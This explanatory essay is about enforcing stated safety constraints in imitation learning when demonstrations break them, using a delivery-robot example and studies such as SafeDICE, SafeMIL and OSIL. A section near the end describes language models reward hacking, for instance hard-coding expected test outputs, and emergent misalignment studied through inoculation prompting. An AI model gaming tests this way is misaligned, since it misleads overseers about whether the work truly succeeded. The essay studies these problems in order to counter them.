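# Enforcing Stated Safety Constraints When Demonstrations Take Risky Routes

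## Stated limits and demonstrations that break them

Imitation learning trains a machine by example. Engineers record a person or another program, called the demonstrator, doing a job. An algorithm then turns the recordings into a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation the machine may meet. A demonstration is a recording of one run, with its situations and the action that followed each of them. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) requires only that demonstrators be proficient, and defines the learner's main objective as replicating what they do.

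The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual reasons for teaching a robot by demonstration. Demonstrating a behaviour can take less effort than programming it or writing down an objective for it, and it can be safer than letting the robot learn by trial and error. People can also do things they cannot easily specify, such as gripping a wet cup with the right firmness, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

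Some limits are easier to state than to demonstrate, because they matter only in rare or special circumstances and so barely show up in behaviour. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about human feedback, which conveys sparse, conditional or rarely occurring limits badly. So designers often give the learner a stated constraint as well, an explicit limit on acceptable behaviour that can be a formula or a sentence of ordinary English.

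Demonstrations can conflict with stated limits. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) define a class of demonstrations that perform the task well but violate a constraint, such as a human driver running a red light. They observe that ordinary imitation learning implicitly assumes that demonstrations are safe. When that assumption fails, the learner needs some way to pursue the demonstrated goal without copying the dangerous behavior.

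### A strip and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a depot to a door, and the direct route crosses a marked no-entry strip. Each crossing has a 2% chance of a collision, which is as bad as 100 extra steps. The designers state one constraint, that the robot must never enter the strip. They also supply 100 demonstrations that all reach the door, of which 90 cross the strip and ten go around it. Nobody kept the runs that ended in a collision, so the recordings are poor evidence that crossing is safe.

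| | Across the strip | Round the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8 | 12 |
| Chance of a collision | 2% | none |
| Average total, in steps | 8 + 0.02 × 100 = 10 | 12 |
| Enters the strip | yes | no |

Crossing averages fewer steps once the collision penalty is included, 10 against 12, so the demonstrators who crossed need not have been careless. They could have calculated this correctly. Crossing would remain the better choice until the chance of a collision reached 4%, or until the penalty for a collision reached 200 steps. Whoever marked the strip may have set the penalty above 200 by counting the harm to the person the robot runs into, but there is no way to tell from the recordings.

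### Reward, cost and budget

To state the problem exactly, researchers keep two accounts. Reward measures how well the task went: here, minus one for each step and minus 100 for a collision. Cost, in the technical sense, measures only breaches of the constraint. The standard model with both accounts is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit to a 1999 book by Altman. Its problem fits on one line:

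**maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d**

Here π is a policy, J_R(π) and J_C(π) are its average total reward and average total cost over many runs, and d is the budget. If there are several constraints, each has its own cost and budget. The general version also uses a discount factor to reduce later rewards and costs, which makes little difference over runs of a dozen steps.

Designers could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for a breach, but they would have to guess its size. In the example, a penalty of 1 step for entering the strip changes nothing, since crossing still averages 11 steps against 12 for avoiding it. Any penalty above 2 steps stops the crossing altogether. The right penalty depends on the numbers in the table, which designers seldom know in advance. A budget lets them state the limit without choosing a penalty.

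*FISAR* (2020) turns a rule such as "Never enter the strip" into a constraint by assigning a cost of 1 whenever the rule is broken and 0 otherwise, then setting the budget to zero. If each crossing counts as one entry, J_C(π) is the share q of runs in which the robot crosses. The policy averages 12 − 2q steps, so the best policy within a budget d crosses in exactly a fraction d of its runs. At d = 0 the robot always goes round, which takes two more steps per delivery than crossing.

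### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold in every run, while a soft constraint limits violations only on average or only with some probability. If the budget in the example is 0.05, the robot can cross once in every twenty deliveries and still comply. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, defining a constraint as hard if its budget equals the lowest achievable cost, which is usually zero, and as soft if the budget is higher, because some runs can then exceed it as long as others stay below it.

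The CMDP formula, which caps expected total cost at d, gives a fairly weak guarantee unless d is zero. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort safety guarantees into three levels. At the highest, the system satisfies the constraint at every moment. At the middle level, it does so with at least a given probability. At the lowest, where they place caps on expected total cost, the designers only encourage the system to satisfy the constraint. A common version of the middle level, which *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes among its examples, requires the system to stay inside a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure.

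A limit on the chance of a violation is easy to confuse with a limit on the expected number of violations, because the numbers can look alike. Suppose a robot enters the strip in 5% of its runs, and enters it four times in each of those runs. Its chance of a violation is 0.05 and its expected number of violations is 0.2, so it would meet a limit of 0.1 on the chance but break a limit of 0.1 on the expected number. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains that the expected number of unsafe moments is never smaller than the chance of at least one. Capping the expected number is therefore a cautious way to cap the chance, but an indirect one. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) reports that methods based on expected cost often have difficulty enforcing a bound on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe region.

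When the cost budget is exactly zero, a limit on average cost is mathematically equivalent to a guarantee of no violations, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if violations have zero probability. A neural network trained to meet this limit may still fall short, and Achiam and colleagues claim "near-constraint satisfaction" for their own training method.

A hard constraint is not always the better choice. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard limits suit cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, but they need accurate models and lead to conservative behaviour. Soft limits suit preferences and violations the system can recover from, such as briefly speeding. The strip is a hard constraint only because the designers said "never".

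### What a perfect imitator does

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Let p be the policy's probability of crossing at the point where the two routes split. The recordings contain 90 crossings and 10 detours, so the algorithm maximises 90 log p + 10 log(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. The clone breaks the constraint in 90% of its runs and collides in 1.8% of all runs, though its training data contains no collisions. If an engineer then has the robot always take its most probable action, a fairly common choice, it crosses every time.

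This happens even when the algorithm works correctly and data is plentiful. Ten thousand recordings in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. Liu and colleagues show in general that a policy's expected cost depends only on how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. A policy that matches the demonstrators' frequencies therefore has the same expected cost, so imitating them more closely brings the learner closer to their violation.

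A learner can still become unsafe when every demonstration it sees is safe. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) simulated an 8 × 8 grid with some unsafe cells, where each move had a 20% chance of going astray. Their expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learner saw 10,000 of the expert's runs, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. It inferred a reward from them and adopted the best policy for that reward, which had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. It had learned where the goal was, but not that the unsafe cells were worse than their neighbours. One small grid is little evidence of how often this happens in practice, but it shows that leaving failures out of the demonstrations can make the learner less safe than the expert. Zhou and Li add that the expert's own policy would also fail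 if the designers later set the limit at 20%.

### Needless risk

A risk is needless if an available route to the same goal would avoid it while staying within the stated constraint. The 2% risk in the 90 crossings is needless because the way round the strip is open and leads to the same door.

"Needless" here does not mean foolish, since the crossing's risk is needless even though crossing is worthwhile on average. The definition also sets no limit on how much worse the safer route can be, because a designer who writes "never" has already decided that no detour is long enough to justify the risk. A designer who would allow the crossing to avoid a thousand-step detour should have written a different constraint.

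If a stack of crates blocks the way round, the crossing is the only route to the door. It has the same 8 steps and the same 2% risk. That risk is no longer needless, but the crossing is still forbidden. In CMDP terms, every policy with zero cost now leaves the parcel undelivered, so the robot has to wait, turn back or ask. In Zhou and Li's setting, too, there may be no policy that both meets the limit and stays close to the expert. They keep the limit and get as near to the expert as it allows.

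Real recordings mix cases where the lawful route was blocked with cases where it was open. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, a trade-press preview of Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, describes driving software whose neural network learned from human drivers to get around obstacles, even when that meant breaking some rules. The demonstration for Musk used trash bins, debris and upturned traffic cones, which is roughly the robot's blocked detour. The same article mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars may copy human habits that blur traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs, where the driver could have made a full stop. The account is second-hand and gives little detail. Still, a network that learns from both kinds of footage needs to tell them apart, and it can't if the recordings leave out whether the lawful route was open.

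### Goal, means and the rule

A demonstration can be evidence of the goal, how the demonstrator prefers to reach it, and how they view the rule, but it is not equally good evidence of each.

The demonstrations are strong evidence of the goal. All 100 runs end at the door, whichever way they went, and reaching the same destination by different routes is about the best evidence of a goal that behaviour can give. The boundary between goal and means is not always this clear. If the firm has promised delivery within 10 steps, speed is part of the goal and the way round no longer achieves it. We could not tell from the recordings alone whether the demonstrators crossed to meet a deadline or just liked the shorter way.

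The demonstrations are fair evidence of the means people choose. Ninety of the 100 demonstrators chose to cross, given whatever they believed about collisions and however much they minded them. The learner has a reason to refuse that one choice, but the crossing runs also show how to lift a parcel and approach the door, which the constraint allows.

The demonstrations reveal very little about the rule. The people who crossed the strip may not have known the rule, may have thought it silly, may have had permission, or may have crossed before the strip was marked. Even the ten who went round may have done so to deliver a second parcel. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Inverse constraint learning, which tries to infer unstated constraints from behaviour, usually gets around this by assuming that the demonstrators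 obeyed the constraints and that the reward is known. The first assumption is false for the robot's recordings. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes a measure that equates an action's chance of being safe with its chance of falling within what the experts do. Applied to the 100 runs, this measure would make crossing the strip look like the safest action.

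### Where the constraint can act

Designers can apply the constraint at four points between the recordings and the moving robot. One is the data, where they can remove, down-weight or label the risky runs, as Burnwal and colleagues do. Musk took a rough version of this approach when he told the staff who reviewed Tesla's footage to train on what "a five-star Uber driver would do". For the delivery robot, strict removal would leave ten runs.

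One way to enforce a stated limit is to have the learner infer the demonstrators' goal and plan its own route to it within the limit. Zhou and Li's method does this, using a program that checks each candidate policy against the limit. Another way is to change the training objective, either through constrained imitation or by giving more weight to rare, severe losses. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses constrained imitation, though for demonstrators who respect the limits.

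The last place to enforce a limit is at run time, where a safety filter checks each action the policy proposes. Brunke and colleagues separate methods that change the policy from methods that change the filter, but a designer can use both. The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier functions recommends roughly this combination, with soft shaping during training and hard filters during operation. A filter might not be enough alone. In the delivery robot example, adding one to the cloned policy protects the strip, but in 90 out of 100 runs the robot drives up to the edge and stops, and no demonstration has shown it how to turn back from there.

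## Removing, down-weighting or labelling risky demonstrations

Designers can apply a stated constraint before training by sorting the recordings. The amount of sorting depends on how often demonstrators break rules.

### How often demonstrators break rules

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured rule-breaking in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 103,354 20-second recordings of urban and suburban traffic in six American cities. They scored vehicles once a second on following distance and speed, capping both scores at 1, which means full compliance. The following-distance score is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds. The speed score is the speed limit divided by the driver's speed.

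| | Three-second gap | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 14.3 million | 4.4 million |
| Average score | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| Full compliance | over 50% of cases | over 60% of cases |
| Score of 0.75 or more | almost 80% of cases | nearly all cases |

Small breaches are common and large ones are rare, at least for these two rules. However, the paper equates a speed score of 0.75 with driving 25% above the limit, when by its own formula the score means 33% above, or 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. The researchers also used a three-second gap, which is only recommended practice in the United States, to stand in for a German law about stopping distance. And they left out vehicles driving below 80% of the limit, mostly to exclude parked and queuing cars. This raises the share of speeders among the remaining vehicles.

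A filter that dropped every driver with any breach would discard up to half of the distance data and up to 40% of the speed data. Bogdoll and colleagues would not want such a filter, because they regard slight rule-bending as socially accepted and worth teaching to a self-driving car so that it does not disturb the traffic around it.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests planners, the parts of self-driving systems that choose the vehicle's path. It has automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs in a driving simulator and 29,000 scenarios generated on real Moscow road layouts, with 5,800 kept for testing. Some scenarios closely resemble the delivery robot's problem, with two routes to the destination and a sign prohibiting the shorter one. A run succeeds only if the vehicle obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

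Eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. PlanT-2, which learned by imitation, succeeded in 5.9%. CaRL, which learned by trial and error in simulation, reached its destination in 73.7% of runs but had the lowest success rate. No standard planner succeeded in more than 1.1% of cases involving signs that restrict the route.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the standard planners than they appear, because those planners had no explicit access to the signs. A human driver who couldn't see a no-entry sign would also take the shorter road. Failures to arrive also lower the success rate, and PlanT-2 arrived in only 56.1% of runs. The test does show that a planner can look competent on the usual measures and still break nearly every rule it encounters.

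Smirnova and colleagues then built a clean set of demonstrations. They added explicit rules, such as braking hard before a stop line, to each of the eight planners and ran them in the training scenarios. They kept only runs that arrived without disobeying the sign, and at most the best two per scenario, which gave 36,828 runs. They fine-tuned PlanT-2 on these runs and gave it the signs as an extra input. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for the best planner with the rules built in. It disobeyed the sign in 3.4% of the test runs, and in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign but did not arrive.

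To check whether the model was using the signs, the researchers hid the signs' identity from it in 580 paired tests, and compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. Clean demonstrations are therefore not enough if the learner cannot see what the rule depends on. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the clean data from that of the new input. It also relied on a simulator that could produce lawful runs on demand, which a firm with only recordings of people would not have.

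### Deleting and down-weighting runs

Deletion is easy in the robot's case because the strip is on the map and a short program can find every run that enters it. But the ten remaining runs contain only a small part of the evidence about lifting parcels and approaching the door.

Deletion can also distort the goal. Suppose some of the ten demonstrators who went round did so to drop off a second parcel. That stop is rare in the full data, but it might be usual among the ten demonstrations that remain, and a clone would then learn to make it.

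Designers could cut only the steps from the fork to the far side of the strip and keep the rest of each run. This preserves the evidence about parcels and doors but adds no examples of the route around the strip.

Down-weighting keeps every run but counts the risky ones for less. If each of the 90 crossing runs has weight w and each of the other 10 has weight 1, the clone crosses with probability 90w / (90w + 10). Because crossing runs outnumber the others nine to one, a weight of 0.1 still leaves the clone crossing in 47% of its runs. Reducing that to 1% takes a weight of about 0.001, which is nearly the same as deleting the crossing runs.

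### Subtracting the bad runs

Often a program can't pick out the bad runs because nobody can write the rule as a test on each step. *SafeDICE*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues, instead assumes that designers have two collections of runs. One is small and contains only runs known to be bad, such as footage from cars that crashed. The other is large and unlabelled, and mixes good runs with bad. The method uses both collections to estimate what the good runs alone would look like.

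Let d be a table of how often each action occurs in each situation, with later steps counting a little less. If a share α of the unlabelled collection is bad, its table is a mixture:

**d_all = (1 − α) · d_good + α · d_bad**

Rearranging gives the quantity they want:

**d_good = (d_all − α · d_bad) / (1 − α)**

At the robot's fork, 90% of the unlabelled runs and all of the known bad runs cross. The true α is 0.9, but the learner isn't given this value, and its result depends heavily on the value it assumes.

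| α assumed | Estimated good runs that cross | Estimated good runs that go round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 50% | 0.10 / 0.20 = 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.15 = 33% | 0.10 / 0.15 = 67% |
| 0.90 | 0 / 0.10 = 0% | 0.10 / 0.10 = 100% |
| 0.95 | −0.05 / 0.05 = −100% | 0.10 / 0.05 = 200% |

At 0.80, half of the estimated good runs still cross the strip. At 0.95 the formula breaks down, because a frequency can't be negative.

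To avoid negative entries, α can be set to the largest value that keeps every entry at zero or above. Jang and colleagues use this rule, computing α as the smallest ratio of d_all to d_bad over all situations and actions. At the fork, the ratio for crossing is 0.9 / 1, so the rule gives α = 0.9 without tuning. The rule is exact whenever bad demonstrators do at least one thing that good ones never do. Otherwise α is too high and the formula subtracts too much, which errs on the side of caution.

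They also prove that the estimate misplaces at most ε / (1 + ε) of total behaviour, where ε is the smallest ratio of d_good to d_bad, but the printed proof has a sign error in a denominator and the corrected limit is ε. For instance, if good demonstrators crossed in 5% of their runs, the estimate would show no crossings and be off by 5 percentage points, more than the 4.8 the printed formula allows. The difference hardly matters in practice. A more serious worry is that the ratios come from a neural network trained to tell the two collections apart. The minimum of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, and an α that is too low leaves crossings in the estimate.

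Once they have α, Jang and colleagues train the policy on the whole unlabelled collection, weighting each step by its estimated frequency in good runs divided by its frequency overall. Ignoring the difference in route length, a step onto the strip gets weight 0 and a step on the way round gets weight 10. Lifting the parcel gets weight 1, even in runs that go on to cross. The main advantage over deletion is that the robot still learns how to handle parcels from all 100 runs.

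The method's weak point is that the known bad runs must look like the bad runs hidden in the unlabelled collection. Suppose the 90 crossers split evenly between the north and south ends of the strip, but all the known bad runs cross at the north end. The smallest ratio is now 0.45 / 1, so α is 0.45. The formula removes every northern crossing and leaves the southern ones, which make up 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%, of the estimated good runs.

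Jang and colleagues tested *SafeDICE* on five simulated control tasks, with data from trained programs. For the three tasks in one suite, they trained one program with a penalty for breaking the limit and another without it, then mixed the two programs' runs. They compared *SafeDICE* with plain behaviour cloning, two methods that weight runs by a learned score, and one that combines a model of the bad runs with a model of the whole mixture. Over 500 runs per policy, *SafeDICE* had the best safety results on every measure except the average violation in the worst 10% of runs on a pole-balancing task, where some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. Its return was low on a button-pressing task, which they attribute to the safe demonstrators' own low returns.

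### Learning costs from whole runs

*SafeMIL*, from Burnwal and colleagues, starts from the same two collections but learns a cost for each step, although the labels only mark whole runs as bad and don't show which steps were at fault. At each training iteration, it draws K runs from the bad collection and K from the unlabelled one. A network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network until the bad group has the higher average total cost per run. Lifting a parcel happens in both groups and can't separate them, so the network has to assign higher costs to steps that are more common in bad runs, like entering the strip.

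Comparing single runs would often be useless, because the unlabelled run may be bad too, as nine in ten are in the robot's data. A group of K unlabelled runs has a 1 − 0.9^K chance of containing at least one good run, which is 10% for one run, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64. On a simulated swimming task, Burnwal and colleagues found that the policy's safety improved as they enlarged the groups from one run, then levelled off.

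The policy then learns by behaviour cloning, with each run weighted by exp(−C/β), where C is the run's learned total cost and the designers choose β. Suppose the network has learned the costs perfectly, so that a crossing run costs 1 and a detour costs 0. With β = 0.5 the robot still crosses in 55% of its runs, and with β = 0.2 in 6%. The stated constraint doesn't determine β, and no positive value brings the crossings to exactly zero.

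Burnwal and colleagues tested *SafeMIL* on six simulated tasks, three with a speed limit and three with hazards to steer around, using 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones. The baselines were behaviour cloning, *SafeDICE*, a method that weights each step by a classifier's score (DWBC) and one that learns a reward from rankings (T-REX). They report a median result 3.7 times better than the best baseline, but that ratio is hard to interpret because they measure cost as the distance from a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. *SafeMIL* beat every baseline on the speed-limited tasks and on one of the hazard tasks. It was competitive on the other two, though T-REX learned a safer policy on one of them.

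The same three researchers dropped a further assumption in a second method. *SafeDICE* assumes that every unlabelled run is either good or bad, whereas real runs break rules to different degrees, as the Waymo speeds show. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, allow any mixture of costs. Their network learns a cost per step from pairs of runs, one bad and one unlabelled, with an added term that gives steps from the same run similar internal representations. A second network estimates the total future cost of an action. The policy's training loss then has two parts:

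**loss = −log π(recorded action) + α · (estimated future cost of the policy's own choice)**

The first part is ordinary behaviour cloning, which stands in for the unknown reward because a policy close enough to successful demonstrators provably can't do much worse than they do. Here α is the size of a penalty, unlike the α in *SafeDICE*, which is the share of bad runs.

They introduce this loss as a way to solve a CMDP with a budget, but the loss they train on contains only the penalty, not the budget. The designers set the penalty's scale by hand, at 0.01 for the speed-limited tasks and 0.005 for the others. Its size then adjusts up or down depending on whether the policy's choices appear to have a higher CMDP cost than the recorded ones. Designers therefore still have to guess a penalty, which the budget was meant to avoid.

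If the robot's fork is treated as a single choice and crossing has an estimated cost of 1, the policy crosses 90% of the time without a penalty, 68% with a penalty of 1, and 9% with a penalty of 10. No finite penalty reduces the rate to zero, because the data contains crossings and the first term becomes infinite if the policy gives them zero probability.

On the same six tasks, *OSIL* was nearly 2.8 times better than the best baseline on average, and about as safe as a reference method trained with the true rewards and costs. *SafeDICE* did little better than behaviour cloning on most of the tasks, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to its good-or-bad assumption. They did not compare *OSIL* with their own *SafeMIL*. On one of the hazard tasks, *OSIL* still beat the baselines when 20% of the bad runs were mislabelled, though it got steadily worse as the errors increased.

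In one experiment, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tried. The bad collection consisted of runs that were both costly and unsuccessful, and the unlabelled collection included unsuccessful runs. There are many ways to fail at a task, and 50 examples cover few of them. These methods therefore need bad runs that complete the task, and enough of them to cover the main ways of breaking the rule. All the demonstrators were programs, so the experiments don't show whether the methods cope with the habits of human drivers.

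### Transcripts that succeed by forbidden means

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They fine-tune a model on transcripts, which serve as demonstrations, and some transcripts complete the task by means the developers forbid. A common example is reward hacking, where the answer earns a good score by exploiting how the scoring works. A model asked for a general function might instead write one that only hard-codes the expected answer to the visible test.

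Two groups independently found the same remedy in 2025, and both titled their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers keep the bad transcripts in the training data, add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and remove the instruction after training. For the robot, this would be like attaching the note "cross the strip on this run" to the recordings and then deploying the robot without the note.

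Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, on Python solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test. The model learned to hack when trained without any instruction, but it hacked less and solved more problems correctly when the training prompts said the code "should only work on the provided test case". Two of the four instructions they tried produced a model that beat the original model, even though every training example was a hack. The hacked solutions still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request, much as the crossing runs still teach parcel handling.

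They got similar results in three other settings:

- A model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which any mention of ambiance went with a high score.
- Another learned maths from conversations that always praised the user's answer.
- A third learned to write persuasive replies from toxic Reddit posts.

The wording of the instruction matters a good deal. In the maths setting, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." removed much of the benefit. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate instructions before training and choosing the one that best elicits the bad behaviour. Across four tests, the correlation between how well an instruction elicited the behaviour and how much it later helped ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. This check didn't work for the Qwen model, which didn't follow the instructions before training.

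One explanation, from Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) in *Inoculation Prompting*, is that fine-tuning changes a model more when the training text surprises it. If the model would produce a behaviour with probability 0.1, its surprise, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 2.3. If an instruction in the training prompt raises the probability to 0.95, the surprise is only 0.05, so the model has little left to learn. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals.

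They also worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One of their datasets consisted of insecure code, and another came from *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 paper by Taylor and colleagues, whose reward-hacking transcripts cause this wider misbehaviour. A single training instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour on every dataset they tried.

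But the inoculated models kept the narrow behaviour even without the instruction, so a model trained on insecure code in this way still wrote insecure code. Tan and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to preserve the narrow skill, but it is a failure for a designer whose stated constraint is "never write insecure code". Unlike the evil-assistant instruction, Wichers and colleagues' instructions named the forbidden act, and their models committed it less often.

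The bad behaviour may also persist and reappear under certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that several system prompts brought it back. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up focused on this problem, retrained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same evil-assistant instruction and found misaligned answers under various system prompts, including a harmless one. Wichers and colleagues found that two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to, and they think that adding examples of refusals to the training data would help.

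Inoculation has a practical advantage because developers only have to describe the bad behaviour, not find the transcripts that contain it, though they must still know about the behaviour in advance. When Wichers and colleagues applied it to clean data, they saw no significant loss of task performance, but one model became worse at following instructions in general. Both groups tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples, and the benefit seemed to shrink with longer training in two of Wichers and colleagues' settings. The evidence so far is discouraging for constraints that must hold whatever the prompt.

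### The missing check

None of these methods tests the learned policy against the stated constraint during training. *SafeDICE* aims at a distribution of behaviour, and its α describes the data, not the limit. *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* learn their own costs, so a total of 0.3 on the network's scale doesn't correspond to any number of strip entries. An inoculation prompt names a behaviour but sets no limit on how often it may occur. Jang and colleagues report the share of runs that violate the limit, but only after training has finished, and the method doesn't use that figure.

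A robot trained only on safe demonstrations would still need a safety check. Zhou and Li trained a learner only on safe runs, and it still became far more dangerous than its expert. A robot trained on the ten detours could also drift toward the strip at a corner where no demonstrator strayed, and it would have no example of how to steer back.

The simplest check is to run the policy many times and count violations. If a policy has no violations in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that its violation rate is below about 3/n. The 50 runs per policy in the *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* tests could at best rule out rates above about 6%, and the 500 in the *SafeDICE* tests rates above about 0.6%. The robot's designers said "never", which test runs alone can't establish, so they would need a model of the robot and its surroundings to prove the limit holds.

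Averages can also hide violations. The retrained planner in *TrafficSignBench* obeyed 96.6% of signs overall, which would meet a soft limit of 5% violations. It obeyed only about 81% at crosswalks and roundabouts, so it would fail if the 5% limit applied to each type of sign.

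## Inferring the demonstrator's goal and finding a permitted route

Designers who do have such a model can have the robot infer the goal and plan its own route instead of copying the demonstrations. The delivery robot would learn from the 100 runs that parcels go to the door and that shorter trips are better, then plan the route around the strip.

Inferring the demonstrator's goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the policy that earns the most of it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Russell. The main attraction of this approach is that a reward describes the task separately from the surroundings,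 so a learner can use it in a new layout where the recorded actions would not work.

### From behaviour to reward

The inference needs an assumption about how demonstrators turn a reward into actions. The strictest one is that they always choose the best route. A 90/10 split could then only mean that the two routes are exactly equally good, since otherwise nobody would take the worse one. Many methods allow for mistakes instead, and a common model makes the probability of a route grow exponentially with its total reward:

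**P(route) ∝ exp(R(route))**

Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of crossing then mean that the reward for crossing is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than for going round, in units of the demonstrators' noise. Assuming twice as much noise would double every inferred reward but leave the resulting plan unchanged. With the original penalties for steps and collisions, crossing is better by 2 on average, so this model predicts 88 crossings in 100, close to the proportion in the recordings.

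The second half of the plan is to solve the CMDP with the inferred reward in place of the true one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sets up the problem this way. The demonstrators act without a limit, while the learner has a cost budget, may face a different environment, and tries to maximize the demonstrators' reward within that budget. Planning is easier than inferring the reward if the model is known and small. With a budget of zero, the robot deletes the strip from its map and finds the best remaining route.

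### Who obeyed the limit

It is tempting to assume that the demonstrators obeyed the constraint too, because it is right there in the problem statement. The model then becomes:

**P(route) ∝ exp(R(route)) × (1 if the route obeys the constraint, otherwise 0)**

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a formula of this kind for the reverse task of inferring constraints from demonstrators who respected them, where it makes sense. It fails on the robot's recordings because each of the 90 crossings has probability zero. The recordings as a whole therefore have probability zero under every reward, so they give no basis for choosing one reward over another. Discarding the 90 runs removes the zeros, but the remaining ten all went the same way, so they contain no choice to learn from.

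A method that tolerates imperfect demonstrators can fail in a way that is harder to notice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method looks for the reward under which the demonstrators compare most favorably with the best permitted policy. If the demonstrators exceed the budget, raising the reward for the strip always improves that comparison, so the inferred reward for the strip grows without limit unless the designers cap it.

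The designers should therefore model the demonstrators as free to cross and impose the limit only on the learner. The opposite mistake is to treat demonstrators as free when they were obeying the limit. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a demonstrator chooses between two options and may pick the second at most 75% of the time. The second is worth 2 more, so without the limit the demonstrator would pick it 88% of the time. With the limit, the demonstrator picks it exactly 75% of the time, and an observer who ignores the limit infers a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of 2. Under the limit, any gap of ln 3 or more would produce the same behaviour.

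They also tested this mistake on a 36-cell grid where the demonstrators obeyed two limits. They inferred rewards with and without accounting for the limits, then lifted the limits and planned again. The learner that accounted for the limits came within 0.002 of the best possible score, while the one that ignored them fell short by 0.29 or 0.59, depending on which rewards it was allowed to consider.

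Planning without the limit can also be unsafe, even when the demonstrators kept to it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that in some problems with a cost budget, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies. Suppose the robot's budget is 0.05, so the best policy within it crosses in one run out of 20. A reward can make that policy optimal only if the two routes have exactly equal value, and then crossing every time is also optimal, though it exceeds the budget.

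The robot's recordings may mix both kinds of demonstrator. If the ten who went round did so to obey the rule, their choice doesn't show how much they minded the extra steps. The other 90 all crossed, which is consistent with any gap above about 3.4 at 95% confidence. It would help the designers to ask the demonstrators whether they knew about the rule.

### Speed or the strip

Even with the right model of the demonstrators, a gap of 2.2 has more than one explanation. They may dislike walking, with a penalty of 0.55 for each of the four extra steps on the way round. Or they may not mind the distance but value something about the strip at 2.2, such as smooth paving that doesn't jolt the parcels.

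Under the first reading, the crossing totals −4.4 and the way round −6.6, ignoring the value of delivery. Under the second, they total 2.2 and 0. Adding 6.6 to both totals doesn't affect the choice between routes, so more runs at the same fork would not help tell the two readings apart.

This hardly matters in the original layout, because both readings send the robot round the strip. Suppose builders close the old way round and open two new paths to the same door, neither of which touches the strip. One is 12 steps over gravel, and the other is 14 steps with as much smooth paving as the strip. A robot that has learned to dislike steps takes the gravel path, which is better by 1.1 under its learned preference, while one that has learned to like paving takes the longer path, which is better by 2.2 under its own. Both paths satisfy the constraint, but the demonstrators would have wanted only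 one of them.

To tell the readings apart, the designers need recordings of choices where distance and paving don't go together:

| Choice offered to demonstrators | If they dislike steps | If they like the paving |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the strip, or walk 4 steps further (the recordings) | 90% cross | 90% cross |
| Cross the strip, or walk the same distance | 50% cross | 90% cross |
| Two gravel paths, one 4 steps longer | 90% take the shorter | 50% take the shorter |

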